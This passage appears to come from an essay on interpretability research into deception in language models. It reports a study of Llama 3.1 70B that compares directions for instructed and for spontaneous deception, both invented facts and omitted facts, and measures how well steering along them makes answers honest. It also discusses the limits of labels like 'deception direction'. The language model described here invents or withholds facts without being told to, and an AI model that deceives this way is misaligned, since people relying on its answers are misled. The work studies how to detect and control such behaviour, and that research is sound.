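A feature that controls instructed deception may not control spontaneous deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts included an instruction to deceive, while others only described a situation that gave the model a reason to. For each kind, Luikham calculated the direction that separates deceptive answers from honest ones.

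For made-up facts, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 (an angle of about 59 degrees), and for omitted facts it was 0.44. Unrelated directions would have scored about 0.01, so the two kinds of deception share something but are far from identical.

Luikham then tested how well each direction controls the other kind of dishonest answer. The model had made something up without being instructed to in only a few answers. Steering with the instructed direction turned 97% of these honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. Without testing random directions, an experimenter could have credited the label with an effect that almost any direction produces about a third of the time.

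The directions that steered deception best were calculated just before the model started its answer, when a classifier could barely tell whether spontaneous deception was coming (53%, where guessing scores 50%). A label like "deception direction" therefore needs separate evidence for detection and for control, and for each kind of deception it is supposed to cover.

### What one case can settle

A single counterexample can refute a general claim. The word "love" shows that head 10.7 does not deal only with names. If the Slugmaster result holds up in repeated runs, it will show that suppressing the "tactical deception" feature does not stop every lie, though the feature could still contribute to some lies.

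McDougall and colleagues showed that one description can cover most of what an attention head does in ordinary text. But they studied one head out of 144, and it had attracted attention because it seemed to favour wrong answers. Other heads may do several unrelated jobs and have no good short name.

We can't estimate from either history how often labels are wrong. DeLeeuw et al. and Berg et al. both chose the features in their deception studies by label, so their samples were not random, and neither team could find a feature that controls lying but has an unrelated label, such as one about card games.
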